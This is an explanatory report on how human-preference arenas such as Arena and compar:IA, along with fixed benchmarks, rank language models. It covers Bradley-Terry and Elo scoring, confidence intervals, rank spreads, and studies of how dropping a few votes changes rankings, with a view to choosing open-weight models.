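# What human-preference arenas and comparative benchmarks measure, and how far they justify choosing an open language model

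## Arenas, benchmarks and open models

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write answers to whatever users type. Hundreds of these models are available, and people choosing among them rely on two kinds of public ranking. An arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A comparative benchmark ranks models on prewritten questions, and a scoring rule or another language model marks the answers. The largest arena is called Arena. It was called LMArena until January 2026, and Chatbot Arena before that.

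### One battle

A single comparison on an arena is called a battle. Suppose a visitor asks Arena for a polite letter to a landlord about a boiler that stopped working a week ago. The site draws two models, sends both the prompt and shows their letters side by side, without the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which set out the method, describes four buttons below the letters: one for each letter, "tie" and "both are bad". A vote for either letter is called a decisive vote. A visitor who can't decide yet may keep chatting with the same pair until a winner emerges.

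The site shows the models' names after the user votes. It then draws a new pair for the next prompt, even within the same chat, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Hiding the names until the vote matters because a user who knows that a famous company's model wrote one of the answers may favour it for that reason. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Users can also pick two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't count. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name.

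Arena asks voters to compare two answers rather than mark each out of ten because strangers don't share a marking scale. One person's seven may be another's nine, but both can say which answer they prefer. Each comparison, called a battle, records only one preference about one prompt, with no reason given. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters judged the models on a single exchange. Arena combines these votes into one score per model using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses.

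### Three ways to rank a model

An arena can rank models on the landlord letter because the person who wanted the letter decides which version is better. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers by the same rule. It works best where answers are right or wrong, so it can't easily rank models on the letter, which has no correct version to compare theirs with. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects, and GSM-8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. The score is the share of questions the model gets right.

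Such tests cost little, and anyone can rerun them and expect much the same number, which Chiang and colleagues gave as part of the reason most evaluation at the time took this form. They also noted that the questions don't change, so the questions or close copies of them can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and a contaminated model gets marks for remembering answers. Another problem they listed is that much of what people want from a model has no agreed right answer.

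The remaining way is to use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks from 2023, each put a fixed list of open-ended questions to every model and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to judge the replies. This method can test tasks like the landlord letter without a crowd of human voters. But the result is GPT-4's preference, used as an estimate of what people would prefer. That estimate may be good for letters and poor for legal advice, so somebody has to check it against the preferences of real people.

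Chiang and colleagues distinguish between where a benchmark's questions come from and how the answers are scored. The weekly programming contests on the site Codeforces, for example, use fresh questions that have right answers. MT-Bench scores answers to old questions by preference, and an arena does the same with fresh ones. Using fresh questions helps against memorised answers, but it has no bearing on whether preference is the right measure.

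Fresh questions also have a drawback, because the models never all answer the same set. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogued set of 128,287 comparisons from Arena, almost no prompt appears for more than one pair of models. A model's standing on an arena therefore comes from thousands of unrelated conversations with different people. Arenas have to rely on random pairing to make the comparison fair, as exams rely on identical questions.

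### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are published. With a closed model, users send their prompts to a company's servers, and the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model is useful to a hospital that may not send patient notes outside its walls, or to a researcher who wants others to be able to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model five years later.

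Choosing an open model is difficult because there are so many. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) counted 104 models on the French government's arena, only 29 of them proprietary. Someone who tried the other 75 on just 50 prompts each would have to read 3,750 answers, then start again when the next batch of models came out.

Makers also tend to publish a model in several sizes. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, comes with 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the smallest takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good graphics card can hold. The largest takes up about 810 gigabytes and needs a server full of specialised chips. So in practice, users usually need to know which open model is best among those their own machines can run.

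Size alone is not enough to choose a model. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, the three Llama 3.1 models ranked in order of size, at 252, 300 and 354. But Google's newer Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, ranked 84th, above the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is thirteen times its size. A buyer who chose the larger of these two would have paid for the server needed to run it and had the lower-ranked model.

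A public ranking is convenient for such a buyer. Arena has shown each model's licence and price next to its score, including an MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, an Apache licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Google's own terms for Gemma 3. Open weights are one way a model can qualify for the leaderboard under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, and the company lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes. That is far more opinions than most users could collect on even one candidate, but they are about other people's prompts.

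### From a Berkeley project to a company

Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 as a research project run by a handful of students at the University of California, Berkeley. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on some 50 models. In April 2025 LMArena announced that the team was founding a company, and conceded that it had not "fully worked out the business model". That September, LMArena began selling a service called AI Evaluations. Model makers and other firms pay for detailed analyses of how models fare with Arena's voters, along with samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery dates.

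Arena has grown very fast since then. When it took its present name in January 2026, it reported 5 million monthly users. By the middle of the year its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors and over 82 million votes since the start in *$100M in eight months*. He also reported annualized revenue of $100 million, which is what a year of sales at the current pace would bring in. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, noted that he acknowledged customers pay by consumption, so the income is not recurring. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, as the trade site HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

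The 82 million votes cover the whole platform, which also ranks image and video models, among others. The text leaderboard, which is the relevant one for choosing a language model, was based on 9.2 million votes across 427 models in late November 2026.

Arena thus earns money from firms whose models it ranks. When it launched the paid service, the company promised to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Only the company's reputation backs that promise. More usefully, Arena has published its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check some of the work, though not the votes it withholds. Model makers may also test unreleased versions privately on the site, which raises a separate question of fairness.

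The French government runs the arena compar:IA as a public service rather than a business, and pays for the models' answers itself. It opened the arena to the public in October 2024 and releases the conversations and votes under an open licence, after removing any conversation that appears to contain personal data. The arena is much smaller, with about 250,000 votes by February 2026, and nearly nine in ten prompts are in French. Termignon and colleagues call the positions in its ranking "indicative rather than definitive", and say that they reflect what users prefer, not how well a model performs a given task.

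### What a high rank is evidence of

That distinction between preference and performance is a matter of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality people take it to measure. Suppose a town uses diners' star ratings to judge which restaurants keep a clean kitchen. Thousands of diners may rate honestly, but they don't see the kitchen, and they report how much they enjoyed the meal. Ten times as many ratings would measure enjoyment more precisely but add hardly any information about hygiene. The ratings are still some evidence of hygiene, since a filthy kitchen sometimes makes people ill and they leave bad reviews. But somebody would have to show how strong that link is before the town closed a restaurant because of its ratings.

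An arena vote is a rating of this sort, recording which of two answers a visitor preferred to a question they chose. For a company that wants a general chat assistant for a similar public, that preference is close to the quality it needs. A clinic that wants to extract drug doses from medical records needs accuracy, which votes can miss because a wrong dose in a tidy table will please anyone who doesn't check it against the record. Fixed benchmarks can also fail to measure what a user needs. A high score on multiple-choice medical questions shows that a model can pick the right option from a list, but doesn't by itself show that it can give good advice to a patient who describes her symptoms badly.

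A high rank supports choosing a model for a particular use only if three conditions hold. The gap between the model and its rivals must be real, not an accident of who voted. The voters or the test must have rewarded something the use requires. And the model the user downloads must be the one that earned the rank, which is not guaranteed.

The question is especially pressing for research in which a model plays a person or a character. A medical school might have a model role-play a depressed patient so that students can practise an interview. A political scientist might use a model to simulate people, having it answer a questionnaire as a thousand different voters would. A user who gets a poor landlord letter can see that it is poor and try another model. The political scientist gets a full table of plausible answers whichever model she picks, and she cannot tell from the table whether another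 model would have given similar answers. If one model tends to agree with whatever the questionnaire proposes and another tends to object, two studies of the same policy could reach opposite conclusions about its popularity, partly because they used different models.

A high arena rank might even count against a model used for role-play or simulation. Arena visitors presumably want a clear and well-informed reply most of the time, but a convincing patient may be evasive, and a realistic survey respondent often doesn't know the answer. A model that has become good at pleasing voters could therefore be bad at playing someone who is confused. Only evidence from role-play and simulation can show whether this happens, and how often. A line in a methods section such as "we used the highest-ranked open model on Arena" therefore gives readers reason to think the model is well liked, and little more.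 If the weights are open, a sceptical reader can at least download the same model, or a different one, and run the study again.

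## How votes become a score and a rank

A model's win rate, the share of its battles that it won, depends on its opponents as well as its own ability. Ranking models by win rate is therefore the simplest way to use an arena's votes, but it can mislead. A tennis player who wins most matches at a village club may be worse than one who loses most matches at Wimbledon.

### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a small arena has three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and has collected 450 decisive votes.

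| Pair | Battles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | 100 | Alder 60, Birch 40 |
| Birch and Cedar | 300 | Birch 240, Cedar 60 |
| Alder and Cedar | 50 | Alder 40, Cedar 10 |

Birch won 280 of its 400 battles (70%) and Alder won 100 of its 150 (67%), so Birch would rank first by win rate. But Alder beat Birch 60 to 40 when the two met, and both won 80% of their battles against Cedar. Birch has the higher win rate only because three quarters of its battles were against Cedar, the weakest of the three, compared with a third of Alder's.

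Comparing each pair separately would avoid this problem but require far too many votes. The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard make 90,951 possible pairs. If its 9.2 million votes were spread evenly, each pair would get about 100, and a win rate from 100 votes can easily be off by ten percentage points. So Arena needs a way to use battles against Cedar as evidence about how Alder compares with Birch.

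### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength and assumes that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If Alder has a strength of 3 and Birch has 2, the odds are 3 to 2, and Alder should win 60 battles in 100. Odds from separate pairings can be multiplied. If the odds are 3 to 2 that Alder beats Birch and 4 to 1 that Birch beats Cedar, they should be 6 to 1 that Alder beats Cedar, even if those two have never been compared.

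Logarithms make this easier to handle, because they turn ratios into differences. A model's score, s, is the natural logarithm of its strength. If P is the probability that model i beats model j, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s_i − s_j

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win for i. Solving for P gives the form that Chiang and colleagues used in the 2024 paper on Arena's method:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

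Two models with equal scores each win half their battles, and as the gap widens P approaches 1 without reaching it.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects derivations of this formula from general principles, other statistical models and stylised games. These derivations make it a natural choice for votes, but they don't show that people's preferences between chatbots follow it.

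In the example, no set of scores reproduces all three results exactly. At odds of 6 to 1, Alder should have won about 43 of its 50 battles with Cedar, but it won 40. The arena therefore uses maximum likelihood to find the scores that fit best. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each vote cast. Multiplying all 450 probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the best scores are those that make this likelihood as large as possible.

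It follows from calculus that the best scores make each model's predicted number of wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual number of wins. Only differences between scores matter, so the arena can set Cedar's score to 0. A computer then finds 1.665 for Alder and 1.344 for Birch.

These scores predict that Alder beats Birch 58 times and Cedar 42 times. Alder actually won 60 and 40, which gives the same total of 100. The scores also predict that Birch beats Alder 42 times and Cedar 238 times, which matches its true total of 280 wins. The prediction for each pair is off by two votes, but every model's total is right. Alder now ranks above Birch.

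### Running updates and a single fit

When Arena opened in 2023 it used Elo ratings, which chess federations have used for over 60 years. An Elo rating changes after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the predicted probability of winning, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. A copy of Arena's old code on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and software, starts every model at 1,000 points and sets K to 4. When two new models meet, each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,002 and the loser drops to 998.

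Suppose the loser then wins a rematch. Because its rating was lower, it gains slightly more than 2 points and finishes on 1,000.02, against 999.98 for the other model. Each has won once, but the one that won later is ahead. Over many battles, such differences can add up. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) describes a demonstration from Arena in which processing the same battles in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

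Chiang and colleagues gave two reasons for moving to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023. Most language models stay the same after release, so recent games don't need the extra weight that makes sense for a chess player, who may have improved since last year. One site also holds all their past results, whereas chess ratings must be updated after each tournament without collecting every earlier game. They had earlier tried to steady the ratings by adjusting K, then by averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the battles. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the battles at once, so their order makes no difference. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil added in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that running scores never settle on the true values, while a single fit to all the data does as votes accumulate, if true values exist.

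The change forced Arena to be stricter about what counts as one model. It had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. Scored separately, the March version had 1,201 points and the June version 1,152. Voters might have preferred the March version, but the gap might also have arisen because that version left the site before many newer models arrived, or because the voters had changed. To check, the team brought the March version back, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. A downloaded model can't change as GPT-4 did, so assuming a fixed score is safer for open-weight models than for closed ones.

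### Ties and unequal sampling

The Bradley-Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, so Chiang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. Ten ties between Alder and Birch would add five wins to each side and pull their scores closer together.

Ties are common enough that it matters how they are counted. Arena publishes a version of the text leaderboard that leaves out ties. In mid-November 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 41,402 votes on the main board and 30,702 on the board without ties, so about a quarter of its battles had no winner. Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats two models that always tie the same as two that each win half the time. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead treats a tie as a third outcome with its own probability, which is highest when two models have similar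 scores.

Unequal sampling needs a correction too, because Arena has never drawn every pair equally often. The 2024 paper's rule made a pair's chance of being drawn proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it. If two pairs had equally variable results, a pair with 100 votes would be drawn about a thousand times as often as one with 10,000. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives public models a roughly equal chance of being drawn, with more battles for new and leading models.

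To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues divided the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair. Votes on rare pairs then count for more, and the scores are calculated as if every pair had been compared equally often. In the three-model example, each vote between Alder and Cedar would count six times as much as one between Birch and Cedar. Alder's score would fall from 1.665 to 1.546, and Birch's from 1.344 to 1.241.

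If the Bradley-Terry formula described the votes perfectly, any difference the weights made would be due to chance. The weights matter here because Alder did worse against Cedar than the formula predicts, and they give those 50 battles more influence.

According to Arena's policy, the weights keep scores unbiased however the site picks its pairs. But they can't replace missing votes, so if 50 votes each count six times, they still represent only 50 people's choices. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of two sets of votes, one of them from Arena, and checked the rankings against win rates in the rest. In this test, Bradley-Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in competitive video games,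 gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven.

### From scores to points

Arena doesn't show scores like 1.665. It puts them on the chess scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The 2024 paper fits scores in natural logarithms, so they need converting, and Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* gives the formula:

points = (400 / ln 10) × s + constant

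The multiplier is about 173.7, which puts Alder 289 points above Cedar and Birch 234 points above it. Fitting the scores in base 10 from the start changes only the units, so the ranks and predicted wins stay the same.

The constant is arbitrary, and a ranking's makers usually set it by choosing one model as an anchor and fixing its score. With Cedar anchored at 1,000, Alder has 1,289 points and Birch 1,234. Anchoring Cedar at 500 instead would lower every score by 500 and leave the gaps unchanged. A score of 1,500 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a score from another leaderboard. In late November 2026, Kimi K3 ranked 22nd on Arena's text leaderboard with 1,488 points and 23rd on its leaderboard for building web pages with 1,658.

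Readers can convert the gap between two models on the same board into an expected result:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

| Gap in points | Expected wins in 100 for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51 |
| 20 | 53 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |

For gaps of up to about 100 points, every seven points adds roughly one win in 100. Where the ranking includes ties, each tie counts as half a win.

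*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the text leaderboard for 23 to 29 November 2026, with 1,527 points. Kimi K3 was 39 points behind at 1,488, so the formula gives Gemini 56 in 100. On the mid-November board without ties, the top model led Kimi K3 by 49 points, 1,550 to 1,501. It should therefore have won about 57 in 100 decisive votes between the two, and Kimi K3 about 43, even though 20 other models ranked between them.

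A model's rank can change even when its score hardly does. In early September, according to IT之家, Kimi K3 was 12th with 1,489 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then led with 1,507. With that 18-point gap, the leader would be expected to win about 53 of 100 votes between the two. Over the next twelve weeks, Kimi K3 lost one point but fell ten places, largely because newer models had entered above it. Someone who chose it in September and checked only its rank in November might have thought it had become much worse.

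Whether Kimi K3 belongs on a list of open-weight candidates depends on its terms. Arena lists it under a "Kimi K3 license", whereas it labels closed models "Proprietary". That suggests the weights are published but doesn't prove it, and a company's own licence may restrict what users can do with them. A buyer should find the download and read the licence first. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is a clearer case because Arena lists it under the MIT licence, which is standard and very permissive. It ranked 28th in mid-November with 1,482 points, the highest place for any model under a standard open licence. The leader that week had 1,526 points, so the formula gives GLM 5.3 about a 44 in 100 chance of winning a vote against it.

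### Confidence intervals and rank spread

If Arena could rerun the same month with different visitors, every score would come out slightly different, so the site prints a margin beside each one, as in 1,482 ± 5 for GLM 5.3. The range this gives is a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, which means that 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true score.

One way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and fits the scores again. Doing this many times shows how much the scores vary. Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with the sandwich estimator, a formula that stays valid in large samples even where the Bradley-Terry model doesn't quite fit the votes. They chose the sandwich estimator because it gave narrower intervals when there were many votes.

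LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the company's open ranking code, includes an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, so the 95% interval runs from 1,117.61 to 1,130.53.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many votes. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of 10 points with 4,273 votes, while Gemini 4 Argon had a margin of 5 points with 20,779.

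When the intervals of several models overlap, their order is uncertain. Arena shows this with a rank spread, which LMArena introduced in November 2025. Arena defines its two ends as follows:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

The second formula should count only other models. A model's upper limit is above its own lower limit, so the formula as written also counts the model itself and makes its worst rank one place too low. The top of the mid-November board, with names from IT之家 and figures from Arena, shows how this works.

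| Place | Model | Score | Interval | Published rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 | 1,517 to 1,527 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 | 1,505 to 1,517 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1,501 to 1,513 | 3 to 10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 1,500 to 1,508 | 3 to 10 |

No model has a lower limit above Gemini 4 Carbon's upper limit of 1,536, so its best rank is 1. Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, have upper limits above Carbon's lower limit of 1,516, so its worst rank is 3, as Arena published. This count excludes Carbon itself, which would have made the worst rank 4.

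Claude Fable 5's best rank is 3, because only the two Gemini models have lower limits above its upper limit of 1,508. Its worst rank is 10, again as published, because nine other models have upper limits above its lower limit of 1,500. These are the four above it in the table and the next five on the board, the last two of which have upper limits of only 1,501 and 1,502. For other models, a reader's count may differ from Arena's by a place or two because the printed figures are rounded.

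Further down the leaderboard, where scores are close together, the rank spreads are wide. Kimi K3's ran from 11 to 32. GLM 5.3 was ranked 28th but could have been anywhere from 15th to 47th.

Arena's earlier method, described in the 2024 paper, gave each model its best possible rank, so it accounted for uncertainty in only one direction. Under that rule, Carbon, Argon and Muse Wonder would all have shared first place. The paper also calculated limits for all the scores together, so that there was a high probability of placing no model too low. Separate 95% intervals don't offer that protection, because about 21 out of 427 would miss the true score on average. But each end of a model's rank spread would require all the scores to be off at once in the way that hurts that model, or in the way that helps it, which is very unlikely. The spread is therefore best read as a cautious range with no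 exact probability.

### Arena-Rank and the method's assumptions

Anyone can run these calculations with Arena-Rank, a free Python package. LMArena says that it uses the package for all of its leaderboards and that the package replaced an older public version the company had stopped maintaining. Arena-Rank includes the reweighting and calculates intervals by formula, which helps make it more than 30 times as fast as the old code. A short example script downloads some of Arena's published votes, fits the scores and prints the top ten with their intervals. An extension handles style control, which corrects for the effect of length and formatting on votes.

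The package also works on any other paired comparisons, and LMArena provides examples from basketball and a video game. If a hospital's doctors compared candidate models on its own prompts, the hospital could rank the models with the same code.

The method relies on assumptions about the votes, so the scores may not be meaningful even when the code runs correctly. It gives each model a single score for all tasks, so a model that is excellent at programming and poor at writing letters gets a score somewhere in between. No set of scores can describe three models if Alder usually beats Birch, Birch usually beats Cedar and Cedar usually beats Alder.

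A chain of battles must also link every model to every other. Suppose Alder and Birch had only met each other, and two more models, Dogwood and Elm, had also only met each other. The votes would show the gap within each pair but not whether Alder was better than Dogwood, because an analyst could add 300 points to both Dogwood and Elm without making any vote less likely. One-sided results cause a similar problem. If a model had won every battle, the likelihood would keep rising with its score, so its best score would be infinite. Neither problem is likely on a site that draws pairs at random and waits for at least 1,000 votes. Arena's policy also requires a publicly available model in every battle, which connects unreleased models to the rest of the leaderboard.

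Finally, the sample of visitors and prompts must be representative. Reweighting corrects for how often each pair of models was compared, but not for who visited the site or what they asked. If most visitors wanted help with programming, the scores would mostly reflect how well models help with programming.

It also cannot remove votes by people trying to push a favourite. Chiang and colleagues proposed a separate check for those, which compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair. Suppose 10 of 100 earlier voters had preferred Cedar to Alder. A new vote for Cedar would get a value of (1 + 10) / (1 + 100), or about 0.11, which is not unusual. If five such votes in a row came from one internet address, a standard test combining them would give a probability of about 1.4% for a person voting like everyone else. An honest voter with unusual tastes could produce the same pattern,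 so removing everyone the check flags would make the public seem to agree more than it does.

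## Checking whether a difference in rank is real

In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points on Arena's text leaderboard, and both had a rank spread of 1 to 3. A buyer can treat the two as tied. Wider gaps need more checking, because the margin beside a score covers only random variation in which votes were collected. It doesn't show whether a few unusual votes decided the order, or whether one score per model works well for the two models the buyer is comparing.

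### Dropping a few votes

In the three-model example, Alder ranks above Birch and won 60 of their 100 battles. Removing 20 of those wins leaves each model with 40 wins over the other. Their scores are then equal, because both also won 80% of their battles with Cedar. Removing one more of Alder's wins over Birch puts Birch first, so removing 21 of the 450 votes, or 4.7%, is enough to reverse their order.

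Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, ran this kind of test on real leaderboards. They couldn't try every combination, since even two votes can be chosen from 57,477 in about 1.65 billion ways. Instead, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models:

influence of a vote ≈ (result − expected result) × sensitivity

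The term in brackets is the difference between the actual and expected results, which also drives an Elo update. The sensitivity is how strongly the gap responds to that pairing. If a strong model has a 90% chance of beating a weak one, a win differs from the expected result by 0.1 and a loss by 0.9, so removing a loss moves the strong model's score about nine times as far as removing a win.

To test whether removing a few votes could change first place, the researchers started with the leader and its closest rival. They sorted all the votes by influence, removed the ones that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the scores. The refit confirms any reversal they report, but the search can miss others because votes that matter only in combination may each look unimportant.

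Removing two of 57,477 older Arena votes (0.003%) was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both battles, the runner-up had lost to a far weaker model. One voter had asked how to package Python code and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer, while the other had asked for C++ project ideas for a student's CV and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 each pair of answers, it picked GPT-4's as the one a typical user would prefer. That alone doesn't justify deleting the votes, since honest voters can have unusual tastes.

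First place was fragile largely because the top scores were so close. Huang and colleagues had to drop 38 votes to change the top-ranked model after removing every battle involving the second-placed model, and 63 after removing every battle involving the second to fifth.

The ranking from human votes on MT-bench's fixed questions was much harder to change. The researchers had to drop 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) before Claude-v1 overtook GPT-4. They suggest this is because the 80 questions were written to separate models on skills such as maths and reasoning, and the voters were experts, mostly graduate students. But MT-bench compared only six models, against more than 60 in the Arena set. If those six were further apart in quality, first place would have been harder to overturn regardless of who voted.

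### Worst cases and ordinary chance

A ranking can fail this test and still be fairly stable when votes are dropped at random. Huang and colleagues also dropped a random 1% of the votes from each dataset, 100 times. In the older Arena set, where dropping two carefully chosen votes changed the top model, dropping 575 random votes (1%) left it in first place in 77 of the 100 trials. When they dropped only 0.1%, it stayed first in 97. In every other dataset, the top model kept its place every time.

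A lead can also look secure in the dropped-vote test and still be due to chance. Alder leads Birch by about 55 points, and 4.7% of the votes would have to be dropped to overturn that lead. But with so few votes, the lead's 95% margin is about 62 points either way, so Birch could still be the better model. Readers should use the confidence intervals to judge whether a lead could be due to chance, and the dropped-vote test to find out whether a few unusual voters decided the order.

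*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes, and applied it to seven datasets, including two from sport. The table shows how many results their search dropped or reversed to change first place.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Dropped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Arena set, human votes | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 (0.01%) |
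| Older Arena set, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 6 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 (0.02%) | 15 (0.01%) |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 (2.16%) | 3 (1.08%) |

These counts show how many changes are enough, but fewer may also be enough. Huang and colleagues changed which model ranked first on WebDev Arena by dropping 18 votes, a tenth as many. The basketball result also suggests that the fragility has little to do with chatbots, since a few results can decide any close contest at the top of a Bradley-Terry ranking.

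Oyarhoseini and colleagues then used a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. For example, they had to drop 19 votes instead of 2 to swap 22nd and 23rd place in the older Arena set. Random changes barely changed the order in any of these tests.

Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. When the researchers removed the most influential model in the older Arena set, along with its battles (6.2% of the total), 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Arena often retires models, but according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it keeps their old battles in the calculation, which should prevent most of these changes.

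### When one score per model is not enough

A buyer who has settled on a family of open models still has to choose a size, and a single score per model is least reliable for exactly this kind of comparison. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the scores on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from one company, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

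log-odds of a win = k × (s_i − s_j)

The multiplier on the score difference between two models, k, was set to 1 for unrelated pairs. If one score per model were enough to predict the votes, k would also be 1 for related pairs. With ties left out, it was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company, so votes between related models were more one-sided than their scores predicted. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%.

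Llama 3 came in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Based on the two models' results against the same other opponents, the larger should win 60.3% of the decisive battles between the two. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 such battles. With that many votes, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about one percentage point. On the chess scale, the expected win rate corresponds to a gap of 73 points and the observed one to 105.

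Voters also called a tie more often when comparing two sizes of the same model (43% of battles) than when comparing unrelated models (35%). If the two Llama models tied at the 43% rate, the larger would win about 37 of 100 battles, lose 20 and tie 43. The larger model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, nearly nine times as much as the smaller. A buyer can weigh that extra memory against those 37 wins more easily than against a gap in points.

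Bakshi and colleagues explain the pattern with a 1960 example from the economist Gérard Debreu. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music compares the few details that differ, and so usually picks the better one. Choosing between a recording and something quite different is a matter of taste. Similarly, two sizes of Llama 3 may misread the same prompt or share the same layout habits. These shared features cancel out, so the vote depends on the difference in quality.

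The idea can be put in numbers. Treat each answer's appeal as the model's quality plus a random part that depends on the prompt and the voter. If the random parts have a correlation of ρ for related models and ρ₀ for unrelated ones, then

k ≈ √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

If unrelated models have no correlation, a multiplier of 1.37 means a correlation of about 0.47 between two versions of one model. The votes fit this explanation but don't prove it, because voters might also differ in how much they like some feature that the related models share. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

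The size of the effect depends on how the analyst treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena did in its 2024 method, lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025, on newer models, gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 with ties left out. That set was large enough to show an effect across related models as a group, but too small to establish each figure separately.

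Family ties between models had little effect on the leaderboard itself. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2024 scores for them, the average model moved by 2.2 points, none moved by more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were on pairs of unrelated models, so those votes largely determined the scores. Arena's order can therefore be sound even when the odds it implies between two sizes of the same model are too close to even.

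A buyer choosing between two sizes of a model should use direct votes between them. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 decisive votes between two related language models gave their win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents had a bias of about 2.5 points, which more votes could not remove. If 43% of comparisons were ties, a hospital would need about 450 comparisons on its own prompts to get 260 decisive votes. The 95% margin would then be about 6 points either way, enough to recognise a 65% win rate as a real lead but not a 53% one.

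The same advice may apply to the many open models made by further training an existing one. Bakshi and colleagues checked a separate dataset that included Tulu 2, which is built from Llama 2. Votes between Tulu 2 and Llama 2 models had a multiplier of 1.18, though this came from only two pairs of models.

### Whether the rating method matters

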